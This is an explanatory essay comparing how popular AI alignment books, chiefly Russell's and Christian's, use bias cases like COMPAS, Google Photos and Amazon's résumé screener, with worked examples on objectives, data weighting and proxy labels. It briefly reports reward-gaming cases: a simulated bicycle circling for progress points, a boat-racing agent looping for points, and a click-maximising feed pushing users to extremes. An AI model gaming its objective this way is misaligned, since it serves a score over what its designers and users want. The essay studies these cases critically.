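# COMPAS, face recognition and biased hiring tools as examples in popular books on AI alignment, 2019 to 2024

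## Alignment, machine learning and the three kinds of case

AI alignment is the problem of making an artificial intelligence system do what the relevant people want. Between 2019 and 2024, several authors wrote books about it for general readers. Two of the best known are *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020), by the science writer Brian Christian. Many of these authors' worries were about machines more capable than any that existed when they wrote. To show that alignment problems were already occurring, they used bias cases, which are documented instances of a system treating social groups differently in a way that people considered unfair. The usual examples are a court's risk score, a photo album's automatic labels and an employer's résumé screener.

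### What alignment means

In a passage from his introduction, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, Christian compares the builders of machine-learning systems to the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures up an obedient servant and then scrambles to stop it from carrying out careless instructions. He describes the alignment problem as how to get such systems to capture human norms, understand what people mean and "above all, do what we want". People wanted this before the problem had that name. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) recalls a command on an old computer, the Symbolics Lisp Machine, called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Users typed it after getting an error, and the machine tried, with surprising success, to work out the command they had intended.

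In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, a podcast interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian tells one of his favourite stories, about a program that scored well without doing what its designers wanted. In the 1990s a group of Danish researchers wanted a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Points for arrival alone would have taught the program very little, since it would hardly ever arrive by luck, so the researchers added points for progress towards the goal. They came back after a long weekend and found it riding in circles as fast as it could, because it earned points on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost none on the other half.

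People disagree about how broadly the word applies beyond such clear examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. One common definition it gives is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) begins with a simpler one, that an AI is aligned if it does what "we" want it to do. Whether the bias cases count as misalignment depends a good deal on who "we" includes, since a defendant scored by a court's software is neither its creator nor its operator. It is also not obvious that an honest mistake should count as misalignment in the way that the bicycle's circles do.

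### How a supervised system learns

The bicycle program learned by trial and reward, but most of the bias cases involve supervised learning, in which a program learns from past examples with known answers.

Suppose a public library wants to predict which borrowers will return a book late. It has records of ten past loans. For each loan, the *input* is the borrower's number of earlier overdue books, and the *label* is the recorded answer, "late" or "on time". The five punctual borrowers had 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 earlier overdue books, and the five late ones had 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The library's rule will predict "late" whenever the number reaches some cut-off, and training means finding that cut-off. This requires an *objective* (also called a "loss function"), the numerical score that training improves. The simplest objective is the number of wrong predictions, which should be as low as possible.

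| Predict "late" from | Punctual borrowers flagged | Late borrowers missed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 earlier overdue books | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Three cut-offs tie on the objective, but the borrowers would probably disagree that they are equally good, because a cut-off of 1 wrongly flags two punctual people and a cut-off of 3 wrongly flags none. To break the tie, the librarians have to decide how much weight to give each kind of mistake. If a wrongful flag counts five times as much as a missed latecomer, the three totals become 10, 6 and 2, and the cut-off of 3 wins. If the librarians reverse the weights, the totals become 2, 6 and 10, and the cut-off of 1 wins. They can't work out which weights to use from the ten records.

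Then the library applies the rule to new borrowers, whose answers nobody yet knows. Chuck Romine described the same sequence for face recognition and "any machine learning algorithm" in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, his January 2020 testimony to Congress for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. The developer supplies training data that contain the correct answers, the algorithm finds patterns that link inputs to answers, and the resulting model makes predictions on new data.

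A rule that fits the old data may fail on new data. The next borrowers may be schoolchildren, whereas all ten in the records were pensioners. The records may also be wrong. If someone returns a book through the night slot on the due date, the library scans it the next morning and records it as late. Training uses only the records, so it will fit the rule to when books were scanned rather than when they were returned.

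Real systems differ from the library's mainly in size. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Christian describes how developers train an image classifier. They show a network one picture at a time, compare its output with the right answer and "fiddle with all the knobs" a little to bring the two closer. The library's system had one knob, while AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of AI, had about 60 million connections by his rough recollection.

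### The three kinds of case

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending, and judges may see the score. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the program's errors fell unequally on black and white defendants. The company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret, so outsiders could not look up how the program reached a score.

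The most notorious image case is Google's photo app, which in 2015 labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. Others involve programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph and were wrong far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

Amazon built an experimental tool to rate job applicants from their résumés, training it on résumés from past applicants. The company found that the tool marked women's résumés down and abandoned it without releasing it as a product.

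### What "face recognition" covers

Popular accounts often call all the image cases "face recognition". The phrase covers at least three different tasks, and a system can do badly at one for reasons that don't apply to the others.

Google's app was labelling the content of a photo, which does not require detecting a face. Software of this kind assigns the whole picture a word from a list that might include beaches, bicycles and animals as well as people.

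Guessing gender from a face is a different task. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (Buolamwini, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020), a primer for non-technical readers, sorts face software by what it determines: whether an image contains a face, what kind of face it is, or whose face it is. Gender falls in the second category, with age and expression. The primer adds that software for estimating such attributes is meant to mimic subjective human assessments. A perfect score would therefore mean that the software always agreed with whoever supplied the labels, even if the person in the photo would describe herself differently.

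Only the third question is about identity, and researchers reserve the term "face recognition" for it. The software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person. Romine distinguished one-to-one matching, such as a phone checking that its user is its owner, from one-to-many search, such as police looking for one face in a large collection. The typical errors are matching two strangers and failing to match two pictures of the same person, neither of which has an equivalent in gender classification. He warned that in one-to-many search a false match could lead to a false accusation. Misclassifying someone's gender also does harm, but seldom of that kind.

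In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial gender classifiers, which one newspaper reported under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2023) point out in *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* that media coverage generally made no distinction between gender classification and face recognition. NIST had made the same complaint in its 2019 report on demographic differences, writing that two much-cited studies of gender classification "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", although people used them to indict the accuracy of such algorithms. The Security Industry Association, a trade body with products to defend, reproduces the passage in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. NIST's complaint does not clear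 face recognition, however. Romine told Congress that most of the algorithms NIST had tested produced more false matches for women and for African Americans. The distinction matters because explaining a failure requires knowing which system failed and in what way.

Writers were already conflating the tasks before *Gender Shades* appeared. In the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), the researcher Kate Crawford followed the Google labels with what she called "similar errors": Nikon camera software that took Asian people to be blinking, and Hewlett-Packard webcam software that had difficulty with dark skin. Under the primer's scheme, the Nikon error is a misjudged attribute, and the webcam error looks like a failure to find the face. None of her three examples involved identifying individuals.

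### Two conversations of about 2016

Crawford's article was part of a dispute that continued in the later books. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might pursue its goals in ways that nobody could stop, possibly causing human extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) counts the book among the intellectual roots of AI safety, a field that took shape from the mid-2010s and was concerned mostly with the future.

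The other conversation was about software already in use. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wrote about the scoring systems that insurers, lenders, schools and police forces used, not about superintelligence. She complained that these systems were opaque, unregulated and hard to contest, and that they applied the same prejudices to very large numbers of people. A lender's model might reject a poor student because of her postcode, for example, and so cut her off from the education that could have got her out of poverty. Research of this kind became the core of a second field, AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes AI ethics as having long grappled with injustice and tangible harm, while AI safety has mainly tried to anticipate risks from growing capabilities.

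Relations between the two were poor. Crawford opened her New York Times article with the warnings of Bostrom and Elon Musk, which had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. She called the hand-wringing "a distraction" from discrimination that was already happening. In a passage that Boing Boing highlighted, she wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a machine predator was perhaps the biggest threat left, but that for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here". That October, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems.

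Christian began full-time work on his book in the same months and drew the opposite conclusion. He told Wiblin and Harris that Bostrom and O'Neil had each pulled a fire alarm, and that he wanted to write about the people who were responding. ProPublica's report on COMPAS had come out the same summer as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others recast abstract worries about AI as practical problems in machine learning. Christian suspected that the two agendas were "really part of the same project", making machine-learning systems do what people want, whether the system was a six-parameter formula for parole recommendations or a language model with 100 billion parameters. About half the people he asked about the idea agreed, and by 2021 he thought it had aged well.

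Christian's claim has held up less well as a description of how researchers behave. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, in which each field linked mainly to itself and the connections between the two were fragile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise call the divide persistent. Christian could reply that his point was about the problems, not about who works with whom, and two groups can certainly work on the same problem without speaking to each other. But a claim about the problems needs an argument from the cases themselves, and popular writers may not have noticed how much they had to show. They wanted O'Neil's sort of evidence to support Bostrom's sort of worry, which it does only if the harms O'Neil described and those Bostrom feared have a common cause.

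In 2016 the causes were far from settled. Crawford thought image systems had a harder time with nonwhite faces because they learned from photos of overwhelmingly white people. She offered no cause for the skew in the recidivism scores because, as she wrote in the New York Times, the formula was secret and the reason "still unknown". If a bias case was caused by a faulty objective, it closely resembles the bicycle that went in circles. But if the cause was a shortage of photographs, more photographs may fix it, and linking the case to a superintelligence that nobody can stop takes further argument. It therefore matters what kind of problem *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and related books used these cases to illustrate.

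## Where the bias cases appear in each book

Christian puts bias cases at the start of *The Alignment Problem*. Russell opens *Human Compatible* with a different kind of failure and doesn't bring up bias cases until halfway through, in a chapter about misuse. Someone who read only Christian's book would get a different idea of how a biased risk score relates to alignment than someone who read only Russell's.

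### Christian's prologue and introduction

Bias doesn't come up in Christian's prologue, which is about Walter Pitts, a self-taught prodigy of the 1930s. According to SuperSummary, Pitts was 12 when he hid from bullies in a Detroit library, spent three days reading a book on formal logic and wrote to Bertrand Russell, who had co-written it, about the mistakes he had found. Within a few years he was working with the neurologist Warren McCulloch. They noticed that a brain cell, which fires once it has received enough signals from other cells, computes "or" if any one signal is enough and "and" if it needs all of them. A suitably wired network of such cells could therefore do anything that logic could do, as Christian explains on page 2. Few people noticed their paper at the time, but later neural networks developed from it.

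The introduction to *The Alignment Problem* (2020) starts with bias. In 2013 Google released word2vec, a program that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Subtracting the vector for "China" from the one for "Beijing" and adding "Russia" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Moscow". In 2015 Tolga Bolukbasi and Adam Kalai of Microsoft took "doctor", subtracted "man", added "woman" and got "nurse" (page 6). The Kirkus review of the book mentions a second result, in which "shopkeeper" became "housewife".

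An invented example with two numbers per word shows how this happens. Suppose the first number is high for words that appear near "hospital", and the second is high for words that appear near "he" and "him". If "doctor" is (9, 7), "man" is (1, 8) and "woman" is (1, 2), then doctor − man + woman is (9, 1). The program looks for the word closest to that point, and "nurse" will be nearby if most of the nurses in its training text were women. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. Word2vec learned to associate nurses with women from the text alone, and developers then used it in translation, search and recruiting software.

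Christian then describes how American courts came to use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, how the Michigan firm Northpointe developed COMPAS, and how ProPublica examined the tool's results in Florida.

He then describes how Dario Amodei trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by rewarding it for points. The program kept its boat circling in a spot where it could collect points indefinitely, crashing and catching fire without ever finishing the race. This is the same kind of failure as the Danish bicycle example. SuperSummary's summary of the introduction omits the boat, which makes the opening seem more focused on bias than it is.

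The three examples correspond to the three main branches of machine learning. Arango's overview of *The Alignment Problem* (2021) lists the branches and mentions the language systems and the boat among Christian's illustrations of them. Word2vec belongs to *unsupervised* learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without recorded answers. Predicting reoffending is a standard *supervised* problem, in which past defendants provide the inputs and whether the police arrested them again provides the labels. The boat belongs to *reinforcement* learning, or learning by trial and reward. The match is probably deliberate, because Christian told Wiblin and Harris that public discussion of AI had lacked "the pedagogical component" and that his book was partly a crash course in machine learning. He needed an example for each branch, so the fact that two of the three involve bias doesn't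 show that he thought bias was the best evidence of misalignment.

Christian defines the alignment problem on pages 12 and 13, just after describing a sexist analogy, a disputed risk score and a burning boat, so readers will naturally take all three as instances of it. The publisher's blurb, which Christian reproduces on his page for *The Alignment Problem*, makes the link even more directly. It defines the problem and then goes straight on to biased résumé screening and the algorithms behind bail and parole, without mentioning the boat.

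### The bias chapters in *The Alignment Problem*

*The Alignment Problem* has an introduction and three parts of three chapters each, "Prophecy", "Agency" and "Normativity" (reviewed in Grabb, 2024). The bias cases are mostly in the first two chapters of "Prophecy", which are about representation and fairness.

"Representation" here means who and what the training examples contain. The Alignment Forum's summary of *The Alignment Problem*, posted when the book came out in 2020, lists the Google Photos labels and the failures of face recognition on minorities among the early cases. Christian also describes how the film industry calibrated colour to white skin before digital images. On page 27 he quotes Lorna Roth, a communications professor, who was surprised that so few scholars had studied skin-tone bias in the cameras and film themselves.

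Christian offers more than one cause of bias. On page 29 he quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who reasons that if more data makes for better predictions, less data makes for worse ones, and there is always proportionately less data about a minority. On pages 33 and 34 Christian asks what happens when a dataset is about as inclusive as it could be, something like all of written English, and "it's the world itself that's biased". More photographs may well help a classifier trained on too few dark-skinned faces, but more text won't help word2vec if that text also describes most nurses as women.

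Towards the end of the chapter, on page 49, he writes that modelling the world as it is differs from using the model, because using it changes the world. A recruiter who relies on an accurate record of who has held which jobs may help preserve that pattern.

Christian's chapter on fairness begins on page 51 with the history of statistical models in criminal justice, which goes back nearly a century. Illinois was already trying to predict parole violations in 1927. Christian follows the idea through the 1960s and 1970s and reaches the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe around page 61. He then moves to the question of which statistical measure should define fairness, and to proofs that some of the measures can't all hold at once.

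He then explains why hiding a defendant's or applicant's race from the program often fails to remove bias. Other details in the record, which he calls "redundant encodings" (pages 64 and 65), together reveal much the same thing. Hiding race can even make matters worse, since a developer needs to know people's race to measure whether the scores vary with it. One engineer told Christian that his managers kept stressing the importance of unbiased models, but the company's privacy policy stopped him from seeing the information he needed to check, so he had no idea whether his models were biased.

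Later in the chapter (page 76), Christian writes that people want such a tool to measure crime, but the records contain arrests. A criminal who avoids arrest goes into the data as an example of low risk, and someone the police wrongly arrested goes in as an example of high risk.

By page 84 he has moved on to transparency and a case that involves no social group in the usual sense. Rich Caruana and his colleagues were predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of their programs learned that asthmatics were at low risk and could be treated as outpatients. The doctors they consulted explained that the pattern was real because hospitals considered asthma so dangerous in these patients that they often put them straight into intensive care. The extra care kept them alive, and a hospital that followed the program's recommendation would have withheld it. Caruana realised that his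 own neural network had probably learned the same rule, but in a form nobody could read.

Christian turns to reward in "Agency" and, in "Normativity", to how a machine might learn what people want by imitating them, inferring their goals or remaining uncertain about those goals. The Alignment Forum's reviewer thought the final part went much deeper into the alignment problem than the other two. The chapters on COMPAS and Google Photos are thus the furthest from those that deal most directly with the alignment problem.

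This order suits a course in machine learning, where it makes sense to explain prediction before explaining how a machine learns to act. Chestnut (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a student review, observes that many of the systems in the first three chapters use data from people to make predictions about a general population. The order is less helpful for an argument about alignment, because the bias cases come long before Christian explains the methods that might have prevented them.

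### Russell's first warning

Russell begins *Human Compatible* with his parents' house in Birmingham, which they sold to the novelist David Lodge. In Lodge's *Small World*, a young man asks a panel of leading literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and the question confuses them. Russell thought AI researchers should face a similar question: "What if you succeed?" He recalls a 2013 talk in which he listed five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity, including extinction, immortality and a visit from aliens, and picked the arrival of superintelligent AI.

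He then warns against assuming it can't happen. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in the next morning's *Times*, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The first existing system that Russell warns about is the social-media feed, on pages 8 and 9. Its algorithm is typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what she sees. Russell argues that changing users so that they become more predictable is a better way to get clicks than showing them things they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the algorithm will learn to push people towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism and perhaps the end of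 NATO among the consequences, though he grants that the code had "a helping hand from some humans".

Suppose a feed shows a woman ten items a day. If all ten are moderate, she clicks on half of them, or five. An inflammatory item has only a 30 per cent chance of a click, but once she has seen one, she clicks on 80 per cent of the similar items that follow. Showing her the inflammatory item first, followed by nine similar ones, therefore yields an average of 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5 clicks. A feed that optimises for total clicks will start with the inflammatory item, while one that optimises only for the next click will show a moderate item, because she is more likely to click on it.

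Russell's account depends on the kind of feed. Christian told Wiblin and Harris that social-media companies used to rank items by a "myopic prediction" of whether the user would engage with each one. More recently, he said, Facebook had begun using reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, so that the system accounted for later results, such as a user turning notifications off. A myopic feed might change people's tastes, but only as a side effect. A feed would have to account for later results to steer tastes on purpose, as Russell describes.

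Even so, the feed suits Russell's purpose much better than a biased image search would. On page 9 he quotes a definition that he thinks has misled the field, that machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions achieve their objectives. He wants to show that a machine can do harm by achieving its objective. In his account of the feed, the better the algorithm does at its objective, the worse things get for everyone else.

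### Algorithmic bias under "Misuses of AI"

Russell gets to bias on page 128, in his fourth chapter, "Misuses of AI". The fifth, "Overly Intelligent AI", begins on page 132 with what he calls the gorilla problem, the question of whether people could keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves, given what has happened to gorillas under human control. Despite its name, the problem is unrelated to Google's photo labels.

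Russell (2019) approaches the subject through human dignity. He describes a scene from the science-fiction film *Elysium* in which the hero pleads unsuccessfully with a machine that serves as his parole officer. Russell argues that giving machines authority over people lowers the status of everyone they judge. Even if the designers are really the ones deciding, he says, they evidently don't think it worthwhile to consider each person's circumstances. This is very close to the complaint about COMPAS, but he doesn't name COMPAS in these pages. Apart from the film scene, he mentions parole and sentencing only in a list of decisions that algorithms may bias, along with loans, housing, jobs, insurance and college admission.

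His historical example is redlining. From the 1930s, with US government approval, lenders refused mortgages in certain zip codes with many African American residents. A lender who never learns an applicant's race can still discriminate if the zip code reveals it. American credit decisions may therefore use only the first three digits of the five-digit zip code. Russell and Christian agree on this point, since a zip code is a simple case of a redundant encoding.

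On page 129 Russell writes that such bias now probably comes from the data, and not from companies setting out to do wrong. He doesn't consider the objective in this passage, so the remark doesn't rule it out as a cause. In another chapter, he blames the Google Photos labels on how heavily training penalized each kind of error.

To illustrate bias in the data, Russell cites a 2015 complaint from *Glamour* magazine that the first woman in Google's image results for "CEO" came twelve rows down and was a Barbie doll. He attributes this to the culture that produced the pictures, because far more chief executives are men than women and people choosing a typical one for a captioned photo almost always pick a man. He adds that Google would still have an obligation to do something about it.

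Russell also argues, much as Hardt does, that predictions about minorities may be less accurate because minorities make up a small part of most samples. This can't explain the "CEO" results, since women are about half the population. Russell would have been clearer if he had distinguished between having too few examples and having too many stereotyped ones, as Christian does.

He ends with the mathematics of fairness. Researchers have found ways to satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness, but not all at once, and each method reduces accuracy and, for a lender, profit. He calls this "perhaps disappointing", hopes that policy makers will learn about the methods, and moves on to machines that run airlines. The discussion of bias takes about two pages. He presents bias as a problem that researchers are already working on with some success, while his proposal for a new kind of AI, from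 chapter 7 onwards, responds to the problem of control.

### A comparison of the two books, and some others

| | *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) | *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Keeping control of machines more capable than people | Getting machine-learning systems of all kinds to do what people want |
| Opening story | Lodge's novel and "What if you succeed?" | Walter Pitts and the first neural networks |
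| First failure of a real system | Feeds that maximise clicks (pp. 8–9) | Word2vec's analogies (p. 6) |
| Main discussion of bias | Chapter 4, "Misuses of AI" (pp. 128–130) | Introduction, chapters 1 and 2 |
| Bias cases | Redlining, "CEO" image search; Google Photos in another chapter | Word2vec, COMPAS, Google Photos, face recognition, colour film |
| Causes given | Stereotypes in the culture behind the data; too little data on minorities | Too little data on minorities (p. 29); a biased world (pp. 33–34); arrests standing in for crimes (p. 76) |

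Among other popular books of the period, alignment is central to Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) and Darren McKee's *Uncontrollable* (2023), which are both about the danger of superintelligent machines. It is one topic among several in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of threats to humanity's future, and in Mustafa Suleyman's *The Coming Wave* (2023), which covers biotechnology as well as AI.

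The other books are about subjects that overlap with alignment. Janelle Shane's *You Look Like a Thing and I Love You* (2019) is a comic introduction to machine learning and its mistakes, and Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a general guide. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that current methods won't produce trustworthy machines. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth's *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019) is about building fairness and privacy into software, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) is about products that don't work as their sellers claim.

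We have not yet verified which bias cases these nine books use or where they appear, and the books' subjects are a poor guide to either. A book about superintelligence may have a chapter on COMPAS, and a book about fairness may discuss COMPAS without connecting it with alignment. So none of the nine is yet evidence that writers on alignment habitually led with bias.

Of the remaining two, Russell and Christian, only Christian introduces alignment through COMPAS and sexist analogies. Russell treats bias as something people already do with machines and keeps it apart from his main argument. Any criticism of this approach therefore applies mainly to Christian's book. That book has been influential, however, and the New York Times ranked it first among the five best books about artificial intelligence, according to Christian's page. Its wide readership could easily make the approach seem like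 a general practice.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Their main analogy is with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy. They take this as a warning that training a machine towards one goal may leave it pursuing a different one. They tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable to show how humanity might die out.

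## Misspecified objectives, unrepresentative data and proxy labels

Most of the causes Russell and Christian give for the bias cases fall under three explanations. People often conflate them because each results in a system that works worse for some groups than others.

An objective is *misspecified* if meeting it would not give the people concerned what they want. Few systems reach a perfect score, so "meeting" an objective here means doing as well on it as the system's information and design allow. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of YouTube, which optimised its recommendations for watch time and clicks when it could have chosen viewers' satisfaction or the reputation of the source.

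*Unrepresentative data* are training examples whose mix of people or situations differs from the mix where the system is used. Stinson describes Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to a system for allocating road repairs. Smartphones were more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, so the app was less likely to report potholes in poorer ones.

A *proxy label* is a recorded answer used in place of something nobody measured. Suresh and Guttag (2021) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* that medical applications often use "diagnosed with the condition" for "has the condition". But doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups than in others.

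### Where each fault enters the formula

Training tries to make a sum as small as possible. With n examples, the sum is

L(f) = w₁·ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + w₂·ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + wₙ·ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)

Here x is the input for one example, y is its label, and f is the rule that turns inputs into predictions. The loss from predicting f(x) when the label is y is ℓ, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Each weight w determines how much its example counts. Suresh and Guttag (2019) wrote the objective as an average in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*. The sum becomes an average if all the weights are equal and we divide by n.

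Somebody has to choose the penalties ℓ and the weights. The librarians chose ℓ when they assigned five points to a wrongful flag and one to a missed latecomer. A bad choice of ℓ or the weights gives a misspecified objective. Unrepresentative data affect which examples are in the sum. A proxy label puts the wrong y into the sum, so the rule scores well by predicting something other than what people care about.

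A bad proxy label also makes the objective misspecified, because the score rewards agreement with the labels. It still deserves its own name because adjusting the penalties for errors won't fix it, and someone has to change what the records measure.

### A worked example

Suppose the training data cover 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and training can produce either of two rules. Rule 1 is wrong for 5 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Rule 2 is wrong for 10 per cent of each group.

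| | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total | Total if each B error counts nine times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 45 | 40 | 85 | 45 + 360 = 405 |
| Rule 2 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90 + 90 = 180 |

If every error counts the same, rule 1 has the lower total and training selects it, even though it is wrong about two in five people in B. If each error in B counts nine times, rule 2 has a much lower total. Any weight w above 1.5 on errors in B would reverse the choice, since the totals are equal when 45 + 40w = 90 + 10w.

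Collecting more data from B gives the same totals as changing the weights did. With the original weights, 900 people from B instead of 100, and the same error rates, rule 1 makes 45 + 360 = 405 errors and rule 2 makes 90 + 90 = 180. One critic could therefore say that the developers set the wrong objective, and another that they had too few examples of B, and both would be describing the same fault.

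It sometimes helps to ask who will use the system. If half its users are from B, the original data were unrepresentative, and giving B a weight of nine restores the true mix. But if a tenth of its users are from B, the original sample already matched them, and adding 800 people from B makes it less representative. A developer who adds them anyway has changed the objective by deciding that errors on people from B should count for more, though this may look like a decision about data.

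A sample can be representative and still contain too few people from a small group. Suresh and Guttag also count this as "representation bias". In their example, pregnant people make up 5 per cent of the adults in a medical dataset. Even a perfect sample would probably produce a less reliable model for them, because it would have less data about them. Hardt's remark about minorities, which Christian quotes, concerns the same problem.

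### What reweighting can't do

The two remedies gave the same totals only because the example fixed the error rates in advance. Collecting data on 800 new people adds information, whereas counting each of the 100 people in B nine times does not. Suppose the true error rate of rule 2 on B is 10 per cent. About two times in three, a random sample of 100 people will give an estimate between 7 and 13 per cent, and a sample of 900 will give one between 9 and 11. Counting the same 100 people nine times does not narrow the first range. The new data may also reveal a pattern that leads to a third rule, better for B than either of the others.

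In large neural networks, the weights may hardly matter by the end of training. Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that the influence faded if the network could classify every training example correctly. This may be because a network large enough to memorise all 1,000 records makes no errors on them in either group, so multiplying the errors by nine still gives zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

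*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports that the effect of importance weights faded in networks that classified images, but a linear model kept responding to the weights when it couldn't completely separate the two classes. The objective explanation and the data explanation are therefore most nearly interchangeable when the model is a short formula with a few inputs. For an image network that can fit all its training pictures, adding pictures may help where giving the old ones more weight would not.

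Weighting a group more heavily does not correct wrong labels. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in group B did what the system is meant to predict, but the records list 40. If each record counts nine times, there are 360 cases out of 900, which is still 40 per cent. A rule that agrees with every record has no measured errors but wrongly flags 20 people. Someone who knew which records were wrong could give them a weight of zero, but could also correct them directly.

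Suresh and Guttag illustrate the difference with two invented colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her program misses more heart attacks in women than in men, so she adds records of more women who had heart attacks, and the program improves. Her co-worker is building a program to judge job applicants from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. It rarely recommends women, so he adds many more examples of women with the same kind of ratings, but nothing changes. More data helped the researcher because she had too few examples, but it didn't help her co-worker because his labels measured what raters thought of candidates instead of how good the candidates were.

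Errors in the labels do this kind of damage when they differ between groups. In the 2019 version of their framework, Suresh and Guttag note that if the errors are merely random, a model with enough data will reach the same result as it would have with correct measurements.

Such a fault is also hard to detect. Developers normally test a model on records held back from training, but those records usually carry labels from the same source, as Passi and Barocas (2019) explain in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts the label rather than the truth, and the rule that wrongly flagged 20 people would get a perfect score.

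### The perfect-score test

These faults are easier to separate by asking whether the harm would remain if the system met its objective perfectly on the people it is used on. This *perfect-score test* is not established in the research literature, and its name is new here.

A model with a perfect score would make no errors in either group in the example of 900 and 100, so the harm would disappear, but in the example of the faulty records it would agree with every record, so the harm would remain. The bias cases divide similarly. A photo app that labelled every picture correctly would never call a person a gorilla. But a risk score that predicted every arrest would still reproduce any unfairness in whom the police arrest, and a résumé screener that perfectly imitated past recruiters would imitate their prejudices.

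The system has to score perfectly on the people it is used on, because a network that has memorised its training records already scores perfectly on those records.

The test cannot detect badly chosen weights. If there are no errors, every set of weights gives a total of zero, so a developer who cared too little about errors in B looks the same as one who had too few examples of B. This is a serious gap because the choice of weights matters when errors are unavoidable, as they often are. If two borrowers each have two earlier overdue books, and one returns the next book late while the other returns it on time, any rule based on that number alone gets one of them wrong, and more records won't change this.

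When the harm does remain, the label may not be the cause. The pneumonia program in Christian's book had correct labels, and the danger was in using its prediction about asthmatics to send them home. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of harm "deployment bias", and their example is a court that uses a crime-prediction tool to help decide the length of a sentence.

More accurate predictions can even do more harm. Passi and Barocas discuss "financial-aid leveraging", in which a university predicts how large a discount each applicant needs to enrol. For example, a $20,000 scholarship would cover the full tuition of one poor student, but the university can instead divide it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them still pays $15,000 a year, so together they bring in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. Better predictions would make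 the scheme more profitable and leave less aid for the poor. The university gets what it wants, so whether the objective is misspecified depends on whose wishes count.

A perfect score may also reproduce existing inequality. Suresh and Guttag mention that women ran 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show the same proportion, which can't be answered from the records alone, even if they are entirely accurate.

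### The dispute over whether bias is a "data problem"

In June 2020 people on Twitter shared a picture in which software for sharpening blurred photographs had turned Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed a training set of mainly white people, and said that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson describes the long argument that followed between LeCun and Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades*.

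LeCun may well have been right about Senegal, but the example does little to support his argument, because replacing one narrow dataset with another only changes which people the software works badly for.

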